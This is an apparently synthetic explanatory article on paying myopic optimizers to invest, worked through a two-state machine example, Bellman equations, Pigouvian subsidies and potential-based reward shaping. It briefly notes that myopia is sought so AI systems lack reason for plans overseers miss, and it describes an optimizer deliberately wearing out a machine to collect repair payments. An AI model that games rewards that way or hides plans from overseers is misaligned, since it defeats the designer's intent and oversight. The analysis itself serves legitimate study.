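# Investment Subsidies for Short-Sighted Optimizers, and What the Designer Must Know

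## What is a short-sighted optimizer, and why does it neglect investment?

A short-sighted optimizer, or *myopic optimizer*, is a system that takes whichever action brings the largest immediate reward and ignores what happens afterwards. It therefore does not invest, which would mean choosing an action that brings a smaller immediate reward than some alternative but leads to better results in the long run, such as servicing a machine while it still works or sending a robot back to its charger. One remedy is a subsidy, an extra immediate reward that a designer adds to such an action so that the system chooses it.

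Some AI safety researchers want AI systems to be myopic, because a system that gains nothing from later rewards has no reason to carry out multi-step plans that its overseers would fail to notice. According to the subsidy argument, such a system will invest only if it is rewarded immediately, and the reward must reflect the action's long-run value, so the designer has to predict the later effects that the system does not consider.

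### Reward, discounting and long-run value

The argument fits naturally into reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. At each step the system is in a *state*, takes an *action*, receives a *reward* and moves to a next state, which sometimes depends partly on chance. The state must contain everything about the past that matters for the future, so that a rule for choosing actions, called a *policy*, needs to depend only on the current state.

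An optimizer usually aims for a large sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. A *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so a reward three steps away is multiplied by γ³. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes fifteen steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes seventeen. Murphy also interprets discounting as if the process had a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step, so at γ = 0.9 the system can expect about ten steps. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and Murphy calls such an agent "completely myopic".

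The subsidy argument turns on two further quantities. The *long-run value* of a state, V*(s), is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onward when every later choice is the best one. The *action value*, Q*(s, a), is the same sum when the system first takes action a, wise or unwise, and chooses well from then on. Write R(s, a) for the immediate reward, s′ for the next state and E for the average over whatever chance is involved. Then

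Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V*(s′)]

and, because V* assumes the best choice at every point,

V*(s) = maxₐ { R(s, a) + γ E[V*(s′)] }.

The second line is the Bellman optimality equation. The value of a state is the immediate reward from the best action there plus the discounted value of the state that action leads to. This replaces the infinite sum with a relation between each state's value and the values of states one step away.

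The equation also shows that the best policy chooses the action with the largest R(s, a) + γ E[V*(s′)], comparing actions only one step ahead. Computer scientists call a rule *greedy* when it uses only local or immediate considerations. Greedy rules often do badly because today's choice can rule out a better one tomorrow. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, point out that a policy greedy with respect to V* avoids this problem because V* "already takes into account the reward consequences of all possible future behavior". A myopic optimizer follows the same procedure but maximizes R(s, a) alone, omitting the term for future value.

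Leaving out that term makes no difference when it is the same for every available action. A website that picks adverts is close to this case. Its choice of advert affects whether the current visitor clicks but not who visits next, so a system that maximizes each click separately also maximizes the total.

### A machine that wears out

In this example, a machine has two states, Good and Worn, and the discount factor is 0.9. When the machine is Good, the operator can *maintain* it, which yields a reward of 6 and keeps it Good, or *run* it hard, which yields 10 and leaves it Worn. When the machine is Worn, *run* yields 2 and leaves it Worn, while *repair* yields −4 and makes it Good again.

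| State | Action | Immediate reward | Next state | Action value Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | maintain | 6 | Good | 60 |
| Good | run | 10 | Worn | 55 |
| Worn | run | 2 | Worn | 47 |
| Worn | repair | −4 | Good | 50 |

The quickest way to fill in the last column is to guess that the best policy is to maintain a Good machine and repair a Worn one, then check the guess. A reward of 1 at every step for ever has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ) = 10, so maintaining a Good machine for ever is worth 6 × 10 = 60. Repairing a Worn machine is then worth −4 + 0.9 × 60 = 50. Running the machine is worth less in both states, at 10 + 0.9 × 50 = 55 for a Good machine and 2 + 0.9 × 50 = 47 for a Worn one. The guess therefore satisfies the Bellman equation, which has only one solution, so V*(Good) = 60 and V*(Worn) = 50.

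A myopic optimizer chooses the action with the higher immediate reward. In Good, running the machine earns 10 and maintaining it earns 6, so the optimizer runs it. In Worn, running earns 2 and maintaining earns −4, so it runs the machine again and at every step after that. This policy is worth 2 × 10 = 20 from Worn and 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28 from Good, whereas maintaining the machine from Good onward would be worth 60. Starting from Good, the myopic optimizer's total discounted reward is ahead by 10 to 6 after one step and by 11.8 to 11.4 after two. After three steps it is behind, 13.4 to 16.3, and the gap keeps growing.

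A system can make these mistakes without being wholly myopic. For the same machine, the best policy at a discount factor below 0.5 is to run it whether it is Good or Worn. Between 0.5 and 0.6, the best policy is to maintain a Good machine but not repair a Worn one, since repair costs more up front. Both investments are worthwhile only above 0.6.

Sutton and Barto's example has the same structure. A robot collects empty cans in an office, and when its battery is low it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go and recharge. Recharging earns nothing, while waiting earns the average number of cans people bring, so a myopic robot never recharges if that number is above zero.

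In both examples, a better immediate reward draws the optimizer away from the investment. Murphy describes a case with no competing reward. An agent moves up or down a short line of cells, and the only reward is a 1 for entering the goal, the bottom cell. At γ = 0, every action has a value of zero except the last step into the goal, so a myopic optimizer two cells away has no reason to prefer either direction and may move either way. At γ = 0.9, moving down has a value of 1 next to the goal, 0.9 one cell further away and 0.81 one further still, so the agent can reach the goal by choosing the higher-valued action in each cell.

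Choosing correctly for this machine takes little foresight. A standard method called *value iteration* starts by assigning every state a value of zero, then repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. When γ is 0.9, each pass cuts the largest possible error by a tenth. The first pass gives 10 for Good and 2 for Worn, which are just the best immediate rewards. These are far from the true values of 60 and 50, but a system that used them to look one step ahead would already choose correctly in both states. In Good, it would maintain the machine, because maintaining gives 6 + 0.9 × 10 = 15 and running gives 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8. In Worn, it would repair the machine, because repairing gives 5 and running gives 3.8.

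*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) gives general results for AI agents built on large language models, which it treats as choosing each action by a score for that step alone. It proves that the loss from this step-by-step greed can be arbitrarily large. In the machine example, if ten maintenance steps in a row earned a prize, the myopic optimizer would still run the machine on the first step and never collect the prize, however large it was. The paper also shows that even one step of lookahead gives a strictly better worst-case guarantee, though one step doesn't solve the problem when the payoff is many steps away.

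The machine has only two states, so anyone can solve it by hand. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated that solving its Bellman equation exactly would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day. For a problem of that size, whoever supplies the missing term will in practice have to estimate it.

### Three meanings of myopia

In AI research, "myopic" most often describes a training objective. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a system to increase the sum of its present and future rewards, whereas myopic training adjusts it to increase only the reward for its current action. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind proposal for training AI agents this way, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) note that the myopic objective is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0, or using a horizon of a single step. The subsidy argument concerns optimizers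 that are myopic in this sense.

A system trained myopically may not think only about the present. Xu and Hubinger (2021), in *Open Problems with Myopia*, distinguish myopic training from myopic cognition and hold that the training might produce the cognition but does not guarantee it. They add that it is unclear exactly what myopic cognition is. Farquhar and colleagues also accept that myopically trained agents can learn policies that work over long stretches of time, much as language models trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) can write coherent paragraphs.

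A subsidy widens the gap between how an optimizer is trained and how it thinks. Suppose the machine's designer replaces the immediate rewards with the figures in the last column of the table. The far-sighted action now earns the highest reward, and a good way to predict that reward is to work out what will happen to the machine. Training at γ = 0 can then favour a system that reasons about the future, because the designer has already included future effects in the reward.

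Ordinary training of language models is not strictly myopic, because it also adjusts what the model does at one token to reduce errors on later tokens. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) compared this with a myopic version of training. Small models of the GPT-2 class did little computation specifically for later tokens; features that helped with the next token mostly turned out to be useful afterwards as well. Larger models did more computation specifically for later tokens. Today's leading models are far bigger than GPT-2, so this trend with size is probably the most relevant finding for them.

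A system whose goal concerns only the present may still act as if it were patient. Xu and Hubinger imagine a button that gives an agent 1 now and takes away 10 in the next episode (one complete run of the task). A myopic agent should press it. But if the agent believes its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does, its own refusal is evidence that the predecessor refused too, in which case it gives up 1 but avoids losing 10. An agent that accepts this reasoning doesn't press the button, although it still gives no weight to its successor's reward.

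Xu and Hubinger compare their button to the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait and get more. Few people ignore the future altogether, but people do give extra weight to the present. Economists call this *present bias* and model it by multiplying all later benefits by a number β below 1, on top of ordinary discounting. A person with a β of 0 would be a myopic optimizer.

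If the machine's owner is present-biased but expects to choose well from tomorrow on, maintaining a Good machine is worth 6 + 54β and running it is worth 10 + 45β. The owner therefore maintains it if β is above about 0.44. For a Worn machine, the threshold for repair is about 0.67. An owner with a β of 0.5 maintains a Good machine but procrastinates on repairing a Worn one. Repairing today is worth −4 + 27 = 23, while running the machine today and repairing it tomorrow is worth 2 + 22.5 = 24.5. Tomorrow the owner faces the same two values and puts the repair off again. Someone with a steady discount factor of 0.5 would also leave the machine Worn, but would never have planned to repair it.

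## How large must a payment for investing be?

In the machine example, the payment can be smaller than the future gain from investing. Maintaining a Good machine earns 4 less than running it, so a myopic optimizer will maintain it for any payment above 4. Repairing a Worn machine earns 6 less than running it, so the optimizer will repair it for any payment above 6. Either investment leaves the machine Good instead of Worn at the next step, which is worth 0.9 × (60 − 50) = 9. A designer who pays 4.01 for maintaining and 6.01 for repairing therefore gets the best policy.

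### The ranking condition

*Fairness Incentives for Myopic Agents* (2017) models a chooser of this kind. In each period a principal, who plays the designer's part, offers a payment for each option, and the agent takes the option with the largest sum of estimated immediate reward and payment. Write P(s, a) for the payment on action a in state s. The optimizer then maximizes R(s, a) + P(s, a), and it acts optimally, however it breaks ties, exactly when

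every action that maximizes R(s, a) + P(s, a) also maximizes Q*(s, a), in every state it meets.

This is a special case of a more general result. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which changes to a reward function leave the set of best policies as it was. A new reward R₂ qualifies if there is some function Ψ of the state for which

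E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the originally optimal actions and no others. When the optimizer is myopic, the term in γ drops out and Ψ(s) is just the highest paid reward on offer in that state. Skalse and colleagues want all the optimal actions to stay tied for first place. A designer who is content with any one of them can drop that requirement.

The condition depends only on the order of the actions, not on the distance between them. To set the payment for maintenance, the designer only needs to know that ending in Good is worth more than 4, whether the true figure is 5, 9 or 900. A poor estimate can be good enough because even a single pass of value iteration, which implies a gain of 7.2 instead of 9, still puts the gain above both sacrifices. Knowing the correct payments is also not enough to calculate the value. Someone who learns that payments of 5 and 7 produce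 the best policy can infer only that the gain is at least 6.

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, come close to demonstrating this. They start with a target policy for a small grid containing a goal and some lava, and look for rewards that would make an agent follow that policy even if it discounted the future heavily. Of about ten million random reward functions, 0.05% produced the target policy, and the best of those worked down to a discount factor of around 0.55. A linear program found rewards that worked down to effectively zero. The discount factor can't be exactly zero because these rewards attach to states, and an agent with γ = 0 would see no difference between the actions available in a state. The program needs the right actions as input, but not their values.

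With more than two actions, paying a little over each investment's own sacrifice can fail. Suppose the operator of a Worn machine can also *patch* it, which earns 0 and makes it Good half the time. Patching is worth 0.9 × 55 = 49.5, better than running the machine (47) but not as good as repairing it (50). Its sacrifice is 2. Suppose the designer pays 3 for patching and 6.5 for repairing, so that each payment exceeds the sacrifice it covers. Immediate earnings plus payment then total 3 for patching, 2.5 for repairing and 2 for running, so the optimizer patches. Paying the full future gain, which is 4.5 for patching and 9 for repairing, changes the totals to 4.5, 5 and 2, so the optimizer repairs.

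Full-value payments also make the same actions optimal whatever the agent's discount factor. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) prove this in general form in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. Their reward is the *optimal advantage*, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which measures how far an action falls short of the best one. For the original machine, it is 0 for maintaining or repairing, −5 for running the machine when Good and −3 for running it when Worn. Since the best reward in every state is 0, no state is more attractive than another, and the action with the highest immediate reward is optimal at any discount factor. Payments that only rank the actions correctly for a myopic optimizer don't guarantee this. If maintaining earns 5 and repairing earns 20, a myopic optimizer looks after the machine, but an optimizer with γ = 0.9 would wear it out on purpose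 to collect the repair payments.

### When the designer cannot see the sacrifice

So far the designer has known exactly what the optimizer gives up. Suppose instead that the sacrifice varies from day to day and that only the optimizer sees it. A rush order comes in, say, and running a Good machine earns 14 today instead of 10. Maintaining it now means giving up 8. That is still the better choice, though only just: it is worth 60, while running the machine is worth 14 + 45 = 59. With an order that brings the day's earnings to 17, the sacrifice is 11 and running wins by 62 to 60. These are one-off orders, so they leave the value of tomorrow's states alone. (If they recurred, V* would have to include the chance of more of them.)

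The optimizer should maintain the machine whenever the sacrifice is below 9, but it does so whenever the sacrifice is below the payment, so it chooses correctly at every possible sacrifice only if the payment is 9. At a payment of 7, it wrongly skips maintenance when the sacrifice lies between 7 and 9. At 12, it wrongly maintains the machine when the sacrifice lies between 9 and 12. Small errors in the payment cause small losses, because they affect only decisions where the sacrifice is close to 9. If sacrifices are spread evenly from 0 to 20, a payment of 7 loses 0.1 per decision on average and a payment of 12 loses 0.225.

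To set the payment correctly, the designer needs to know the investment's future value but doesn't need to know its present costs, because the optimizer already takes those into account.

Economists have long called this kind of payment a corrective, or Pigouvian, tax or subsidy. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou compares what an investment yields to the investor with what it yields to everyone. Where the two differ, self-interested people invest too much or too little, and the state can correct this with "bounties and taxes". One of Pigou's cases closely resembles that of the machine. A tenant farmer whose lease lets him return the land in whatever condition it is in gets almost none of the later benefit of looking after it. Near the end of a tenancy, farmers often took so much out of the land that it yielded markedly less for some years.

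The tenant may foresee the benefit but not own it, while a myopic optimizer gives it no weight whoever owns it. Either way, the same amount is left out of the decision. *Energy Policy with Externalities and Internalities* (Allcott, Mullainathan and Taubinsky, 2012) applies the same logic to buyers who undervalue their own future energy costs, where the ideal correction exactly offsets what each buyer ignores.

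Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, show that the state can set the right pollution tax if it knows the harm, even if only the firm knows what it would cost to cut its pollution. If the tax equals the harm at each level of pollution, the firm minimizes its own costs plus the harm, which is what a fully informed state would want minimized. If the state is unsure of the harm, the best it can do is set the tax equal to the expected harm. Likewise, a designer who thinks the future gain is equally likely to be 6 or 12 should pay the machine 9. The state has to revise the tax when the harm changes, but not when the firm's costs change.

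This reasoning assumes that harm and costs are unrelated, which Kaplow and Shavell think is usually reasonable for pollution. The assumption would be less reasonable for a machine.

A rush order today may mean more will follow, and a Good machine is worth more in a busy season. A constant payment of 9 would then be too low on the days when the sacrifice is large.

Liability avoids the need to forecast harm. As Shavell (2011) notes in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, the state only has to make injurers pay for the harm that occurs. Liability deters people and firms because they expect to pay. It works less well when injurers may escape a lawsuit, and Shavell would use a tax to make up for that weakness. A myopic optimizer is the extreme case because a charge at the next step has no effect on its current choice, so the immediate payment must provide the entire incentive.

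When payments are made in money, not knowing how much each participant sacrifices makes a scheme more expensive. *Green Auctions and Reduction of Information Rents in Payments for Environmental Services* puts the cost of joining a conservation scheme in Sunan County, China, at between 103.8 and 774.9 yuan per hectare. An experimental auction with a single price paid participants an average of 140 yuan per hectare more than their costs and enrolled 70 of them. Paying people exactly their costs would have enrolled 93 for about the same budget. In Costa Rica, according to *Do Payments Pay Off?*, farms in a forest scheme with uniform payments had an average of 76 hectares under contract, but the contracts added only about 10 hectares of forest over eight years. Much of the money went to owners who would have kept their trees anyway. The designer of an AI doesn't have to worry about this expense,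 because a payment in training is only a number added to the reward.

Reimbursing the optimizer for whatever it gives up would encourage wasteful investments. Pigou explains that some improvements to land add less to its value than they cost, and a tenant who gets the cost back has no reason to avoid them. Likewise, if a designer refunds every sacrifice plus 0.01, the optimizer will maintain the machine even on a day when running it would have earned 100. British law mostly rejected cost as the basis for compensation and required the landlord's consent to some kinds of improvement. Under an Irish act of 1906, if the landlord of a town property objected, a county court had to decide whether the improvement was reasonable and forecast whether it would add to the letting value.

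### Strong claim, weak claim and flat rules

The payments must make an action that is best in the long run rank highest, so whoever sets them must know, or happen to be right about, whether the investment is worth more or less than the sacrifice. This is the weak version of the subsidy argument. The strong version, that the payment must encode the action's long-run value, is false in general, since payments of 4.01 and 6.01 are enough for the machine and neither encodes 9. How much more the designer must know depends on how much the hidden sacrifice can vary. If it is always either 4 or 12, any payment between those figures gives the right choice. If it can be anything from 0 to 20, only a payment of 9 does, and the strong version holds.

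The weak version is not always much easier to satisfy. Knowing the best action in every state means knowing the best policy, and in large problems, people usually find that policy by estimating values.

Flat rules look like a counterexample even to the weak version, but their designer still has to choose which action to subsidize. A designer who always pays 7 for servicing the machine gets the best policy without calculating anything. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) reports a simulation in which such a rule helped. A learning agent could take a detour that reduced the build-up of pollution, and a principal offered the same subsidy for the detour in every state. The agent came to take the detour more often early in each episode, and pollution fell. The principal did not need a value for each state, but whoever designed the subsidy had already picked out the detour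 as the action worth paying for. The agent was an ordinary reinforcement learner whose interests differed from the principal's, so this is evidence about flat subsidies more than about myopia.

A flat rule relies on a past judgement of this kind, which can be wrong. Preventive maintenance programmes were long based on the belief that, because parts wear out, more frequent overhauls make equipment more reliable. According to WBDG, a guide to building design, Nowlan and Heap examined that belief and concluded that overhauling equipment purely by age would have "little or no effect on the failure rate", whatever the age limit. A subsidy for overhauls at a fixed age would therefore have improved reliability very little. The judgement can also go out of date. If the owner is going to scrap the machine after today, its condition tomorrow is worth nothing, and an optimizer still paid 7 to maintain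 it wastes 4.

Setting one flat payment for many different cases can take more knowledge than setting a separate payment for each. Kaplow and Shavell point out that when the harm per unit varies, a state choosing the best single tax rate needs to know the likely costs as well as the harm. Suppose a designer must offer one payment for two machines, whose upkeep is worth 9 and 3. If the hidden sacrifices on both are spread evenly from 0 to 20, the best single payment is 6. If the sacrifice on the second machine is always above 10, the best payment is 9, because the second optimizer will rightly refuse it. Separate payments of 9 and 3 would be right in both situations, without the designer knowing anything about the sacrifices.

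Sowerby and colleagues found a similar drawback of flat rates in a chain of 60 states with a goal at one end. With the same reward at every subgoal, an agent needed a discount factor of about 0.95 to follow the target policy reliably. It needed only 0.82 when the rewards rose towards the goal, and 0.21 when every state had its own reward, so it needed less foresight when the rewards followed its progress more closely. The flat subgoal rewards also slowed learning compared with rewarding only the goal and penalizing each step.

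### The value depends on what happens afterwards

The figure of 9 is based on the assumption that the operator will make the best choice at every later step. Under other assumptions about later behaviour, the investment has a different value.

| What the operator does later | Value of Good | Value of Worn | Worth of ending in Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintains when Good, repairs when Worn | 60 | 50 | 9 |
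| Maintains when Good, never repairs | 60 | 20 | 36 |
| Runs when Good, repairs when Worn | 33.7 | 26.3 | 6.6 |
| Always runs | 28 | 20 | 7.2 |

A designer who pays for both investments at every step can rely on the first row, because those payments produce the later behaviour it assumes. A change in the later payments changes the value of maintaining the machine today, even though the action itself is the same. If the designer stops paying for repairs, a myopic optimizer will never repair the machine again. A Worn machine then stays Worn, so keeping it Good is worth 36, and a payment of 9 for maintenance is far too low for days with large rush orders. If all later payments stop, keeping it Good is worth only 7.2, and a payment of 9 today makes the optimizer accept some sacrifices that are not worthwhile.

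Pigou noticed an instance of this in the law on farm tenancies. The Agricultural Holdings Act of 1906 set an outgoing tenant's compensation at what the improvements were worth to an incoming tenant. Pigou argued that it should have been what they were worth to the landlord, since the land might stand unlet for a while and the improvements would yield less in the meantime. The error was slight, because most improvements wore out within a few years.

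It can matter much more when the investment is a step in a chain of reasoning. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) train language models on mathematics problems by rewarding each step according to how much it raises the chance of reaching the right answer. That chance depends on which model finishes the problem, so they use a separate model, the *prover*, to continue from each step. A very strong prover can recover from a bad step as easily as it can build on a good one, so both steps score 0. A very weak prover fails from either, so its scores don't distinguish them either. A prover between these extremes may succeed only from the good step, which then scores higher. With suitable provers, training needed five to six times fewer samples than training on final answers alone, and accuracy rose by more than 6%. Some of the useful provers were weaker than the model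 in training.

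## How does potential-based reward shaping put long-run value into immediate reward?

A designer can pay for states instead of actions. In *potential-based shaping*, the designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and whenever the agent moves from a state s to a next state s′, adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. Apart from the discount, the agent receives the rise in potential when it moves to a better-rated state and pays back the fall when it moves to a worse one.

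Computer scientists developed this method for far-sighted agents, which learn slowly when rewards are rare. Extra rewards along the way can speed up learning, but they can also change what the agent learns. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal and did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point. Klassen's slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), reproduce the problem on a short line of positions. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward then gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so each round trip gives 1. Without discounting, an agent can collect more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If the designer instead uses potentials that rise by 3 with each position closer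 to the goal, the agent also loses 3 for each move back, so each round trip gives −2.

### The theorem and what it leaves open

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping never changes which policies are optimal, whatever potentials the designer chooses. *Reward Shaping*, a set of lecture notes, credits Porteus with a similar result in 1975. To see why it holds, add up the discounted shaping rewards along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

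[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and the same happens at every later step. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence where it starts, so shaping changes the total reward of every policy by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. The same argument applies from any state s, so the action values become Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, the best action in each state is the same as before.

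Ng and colleagues also proved that if an added reward is not potential-based, there is some environment, with its own transition probabilities and original reward, in which every policy that is optimal with the addition is suboptimal without it. The potential-based form is therefore necessary if a designer wants a guarantee against this before knowing how the environment works. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that readers sometimes misread this result to mean that all useful shaping must be potential-based.

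The payments of 4.01 for maintaining the machine and 6.01 for repairing it are not potential-based, yet they leave the best policy unchanged even for an agent with γ = 0.9, because the designer calculated them for this machine. If running the machine turned out to do no damage, running a Good machine would be the better choice, earning 10 per step against 6 for maintaining it. But the payment would raise the reward for maintenance to 10.01, and the agent would choose that instead. Potential-based shaping would add the same amount to both actions, since both would then lead to Good, so running would remain the better choice.

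The original proof of necessity assumes that the designer cannot rule out any transition, even a jump between distant parts of the environment. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, weakened this assumption. A designer may know, for example, that a robot can only move to neighbouring cells, but not know where the walls are. Potentials are still the only safe addition, provided that the agent might be able to control which of the possible next states it reaches. Only a designer who knows how the particular task behaves can use the wider set of changes that Skalse and colleagues worked out.

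Tasks that end need one more condition, because after the final step T the term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not vanish and depends on where the agent finishes. The standard solution is to set the potential to zero at the end of the task. Suppose the owner will scrap the machine after today. Running a Good machine earns 10 and maintaining it earns 6, so running is best. If the designer uses potentials of 60 for Good and 50 for Worn and keeps them after the last step, maintaining has a shaped reward of 6 + 54 − 60 = 0 and running has 10 + 45 − 60 = −5, so the agent wrongly maintains. With a final potential of zero, the shaped rewards are −54 for maintaining and −50 for running, so the agent runs the machine. The zero applies only at the end of the task, so Good keeps its potential of 60 on every earlier day.

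Designers also cut training episodes short only to save computing time. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that shaping still keeps the same policy optimal if the cut-off comes late enough. In tasks where the agent only has to reach a goal, shaping also preserves the order of all policies that reach it before the cut-off. Unlike a real ending, this kind of cut-off stops a task that would have continued. If the potential is exactly V*, the leftover term γᵀV*(s_T) is the value of the part cut off, and setting it to zero would discard correct information.

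### Long-run value as the potential

The theorem allows any potential, but Ng and colleagues' results point to V* as an especially good one. With Φ = V*, the shaped reward, averaged over chance, is

R(s, a) + γE[V*(s′)] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s),

which is the optimal advantage that Knox and colleagues studied as a reward. The table gives it for the machine, alongside the rewards that result if the designer swaps the two states and assigns 50 to Good and 60 to Worn.

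| State | Action | Original reward | Shaped, Φ = V* (Good 60, Worn 50) | Shaped, Φ swapped (Good 50, Worn 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | maintain | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Good | run | 10 | −5 | 14 |
| Worn | run | 2 | −3 | −4 |
| Worn | repair | −4 | 0 | −19 |

When Φ = V*, the negative shaped reward for a mistake equals the long-run value lost by making it once, so a myopic optimizer follows the best policy. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (Zou, Ren and colleagues, 2019) describes this as the most efficient shaping possible, because an agent can recognize a mistake from the next reward alone.

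Only the γΦ(s′) term in the shaping formula affects a myopic optimizer's choice, because −Φ(s) is the same for every action available in a state. The value of γΦ(s′) is 54 for ending in Good and 45 for ending in Worn. The difference of 9 is the subsidy that leads to the right choice whatever the size of the sacrifice, and the designer doesn't have to work out a subsidy for each action.

The −Φ(s) term is there for agents that look ahead, which might otherwise leave a good state on purpose to collect a bonus for returning. In Klassen's example of a line of positions, with a simple bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, a myopic agent compares 2 for going forward with −1 for going back and heads straight for the goal. Only an agent that counts future bonuses has a reason to move back and forth to collect the bonus repeatedly.

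Paying by state also reduces what the designer has to know. The designer needs one number for each state and doesn't have to predict where an action will lead, because the payment can wait until the next state is known. The designer has to foresee only what happens from that state onward. For example, patching a Worn machine has a shaped reward of 4 when the patch works and −5 when it fails, and each happens half the time. The average is −0.5, which is exactly how far patching falls short of repairing in the long run, and the optimizer can learn that average from experience.

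*The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) defines an environment's *reward horizon* as roughly the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback. Shaping with V* reduces this horizon to one, so the feedback from a single step is enough to identify the best action. In the paper's experiment, a simulated two-legged walker took about 30 actions per episode and received the same shaping signal at different delays. It first averaged 11 metres after 1,400 episodes when the signal came with every action, 2,700 when it came as an average every five actions, 4,500 when it came as an average every fifteen, and 7,000 without shaping. Delay only slowed this learner down, because it took later rewards into account. For a myopic learner, a signal that arrives every fifth action would affect only that fifth action.

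### A bad potential misleads an agent that lacks foresight

The theorem assumes that the agent uses the same discount factor as the shaping formula. A far-sighted agent with γ = 0.9 still chooses the right actions even with the swapped potentials in the last column of the table. When the machine is Good, its shaped action values are 10 for maintaining and 5 for running. When the machine is Worn, they are −10 for repairing and −13 for running. The right action's value is higher by 5 and 3 respectively, the same margins as before.

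A myopic optimizer compares only immediate rewards. It runs a Good machine because that yields 14 rather than 1, and keeps running it when it is Worn because that yields −4 rather than −19. Shaping has made the problem worse, since maintaining a Good machine now looks 13 worse than running it, up from 4. The optimizer never maintains the machine, and the theorem doesn't rule this out.

Experience can correct the designer's error only if the agent takes later rewards into account. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that learners such as Q-learning, a standard method that estimates action values from experience, make the same updates whether they receive shaping rewards or start with the potentials as their first guess at the values. If the potentials are bad, a far-sighted learner therefore starts with a bad guess and gradually corrects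 it using later rewards. A myopic learner multiplies those rewards by zero, so its choices continue to reflect the designer's potentials however long it trains.

For the same reason, a designer can eventually remove shaping from a far-sighted agent but not from a myopic one. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, which reduces the shaping rewards during training so that the agent ends up optimizing the original reward. A far-sighted agent can then keep the good behavior that shaping helped it find, but a myopic optimizer would go back to running the machine.

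A myopic optimizer also needs a more detailed potential than a far-sighted one does. In one of Ng and colleagues' test problems, as Klassen describes it, an agent on a grid has to pick up four flags in order and then reach a goal. One of their potentials depended only on how many flags the agent had collected. A far-sighted learner can learn from this potential that flags are worth collecting, and it can work out how to reach them. A myopic agent several cells from the next flag would get the same reward whichever way it moved, so it needs a potential that rises with every useful step.

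Most agents are neither wholly myopic nor as patient as their designer would like. Suppose the designer shapes rewards with γ but the agent discounts by a smaller factor γ′. The shaping term splits into two parts:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = (γ − γ′)Φ(s′) + [γ′Φ(s′) − Φ(s)].

The part in square brackets is potential-based shaping for an agent with discount factor γ′, so by the theorem it does not change which policies are best for that agent. The agent therefore behaves as if its reward were

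R(s, a) + (γ − γ′)Φ(s′).

The designer's estimate is weighted in proportion to the foresight the agent lacks. If γ′ = γ, the estimate does not affect the best policy. If γ′ = 0, its weight is γ and the agent considers nothing else about the future.

With the swapped potentials, an agent needs a discount factor of 0.75 instead of 0.6 to maintain the machine fully, because its foresight has to overcome the designer's error as well as the cost of repair.

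### Trading a shorter horizon for bias

*Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) builds a training method on this formula, using a prior guess at V*, called the *heuristic*, as Φ. The method lowers the agent's discount factor from γ to γ′ = λγ, where λ is between 0 and 1, and adds (1 − λ)γΦ(s′) to each reward. This addition equals (γ − γ′)Φ(s′). At λ = 1 the agent faces the original problem, and at λ = 0 it is fully myopic.

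They shorten the horizon to speed up learning. The experience an agent needs can grow with the square of the horizon or faster, and some systems that learned to play video games faced thousands of decisions per game. Cheng and colleagues split a trained agent's total loss into *regret*, the loss from not fully solving the shortened problem, and *bias*, the loss from having solved the shortened problem instead of the real one. Lowering λ makes the regret easier to reduce with limited experience, but it gives errors in the heuristic more influence. The bias is zero at λ = 1 for any heuristic, and at every λ if the heuristic is exactly V*.

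A small λ also limits which training methods the designer can use. If training improves a myopic agent's choice only in the starting state, the agent will not learn what to do in other states. Cheng and colleagues therefore require a learning method that reduces errors in all the states the agent goes on to visit.

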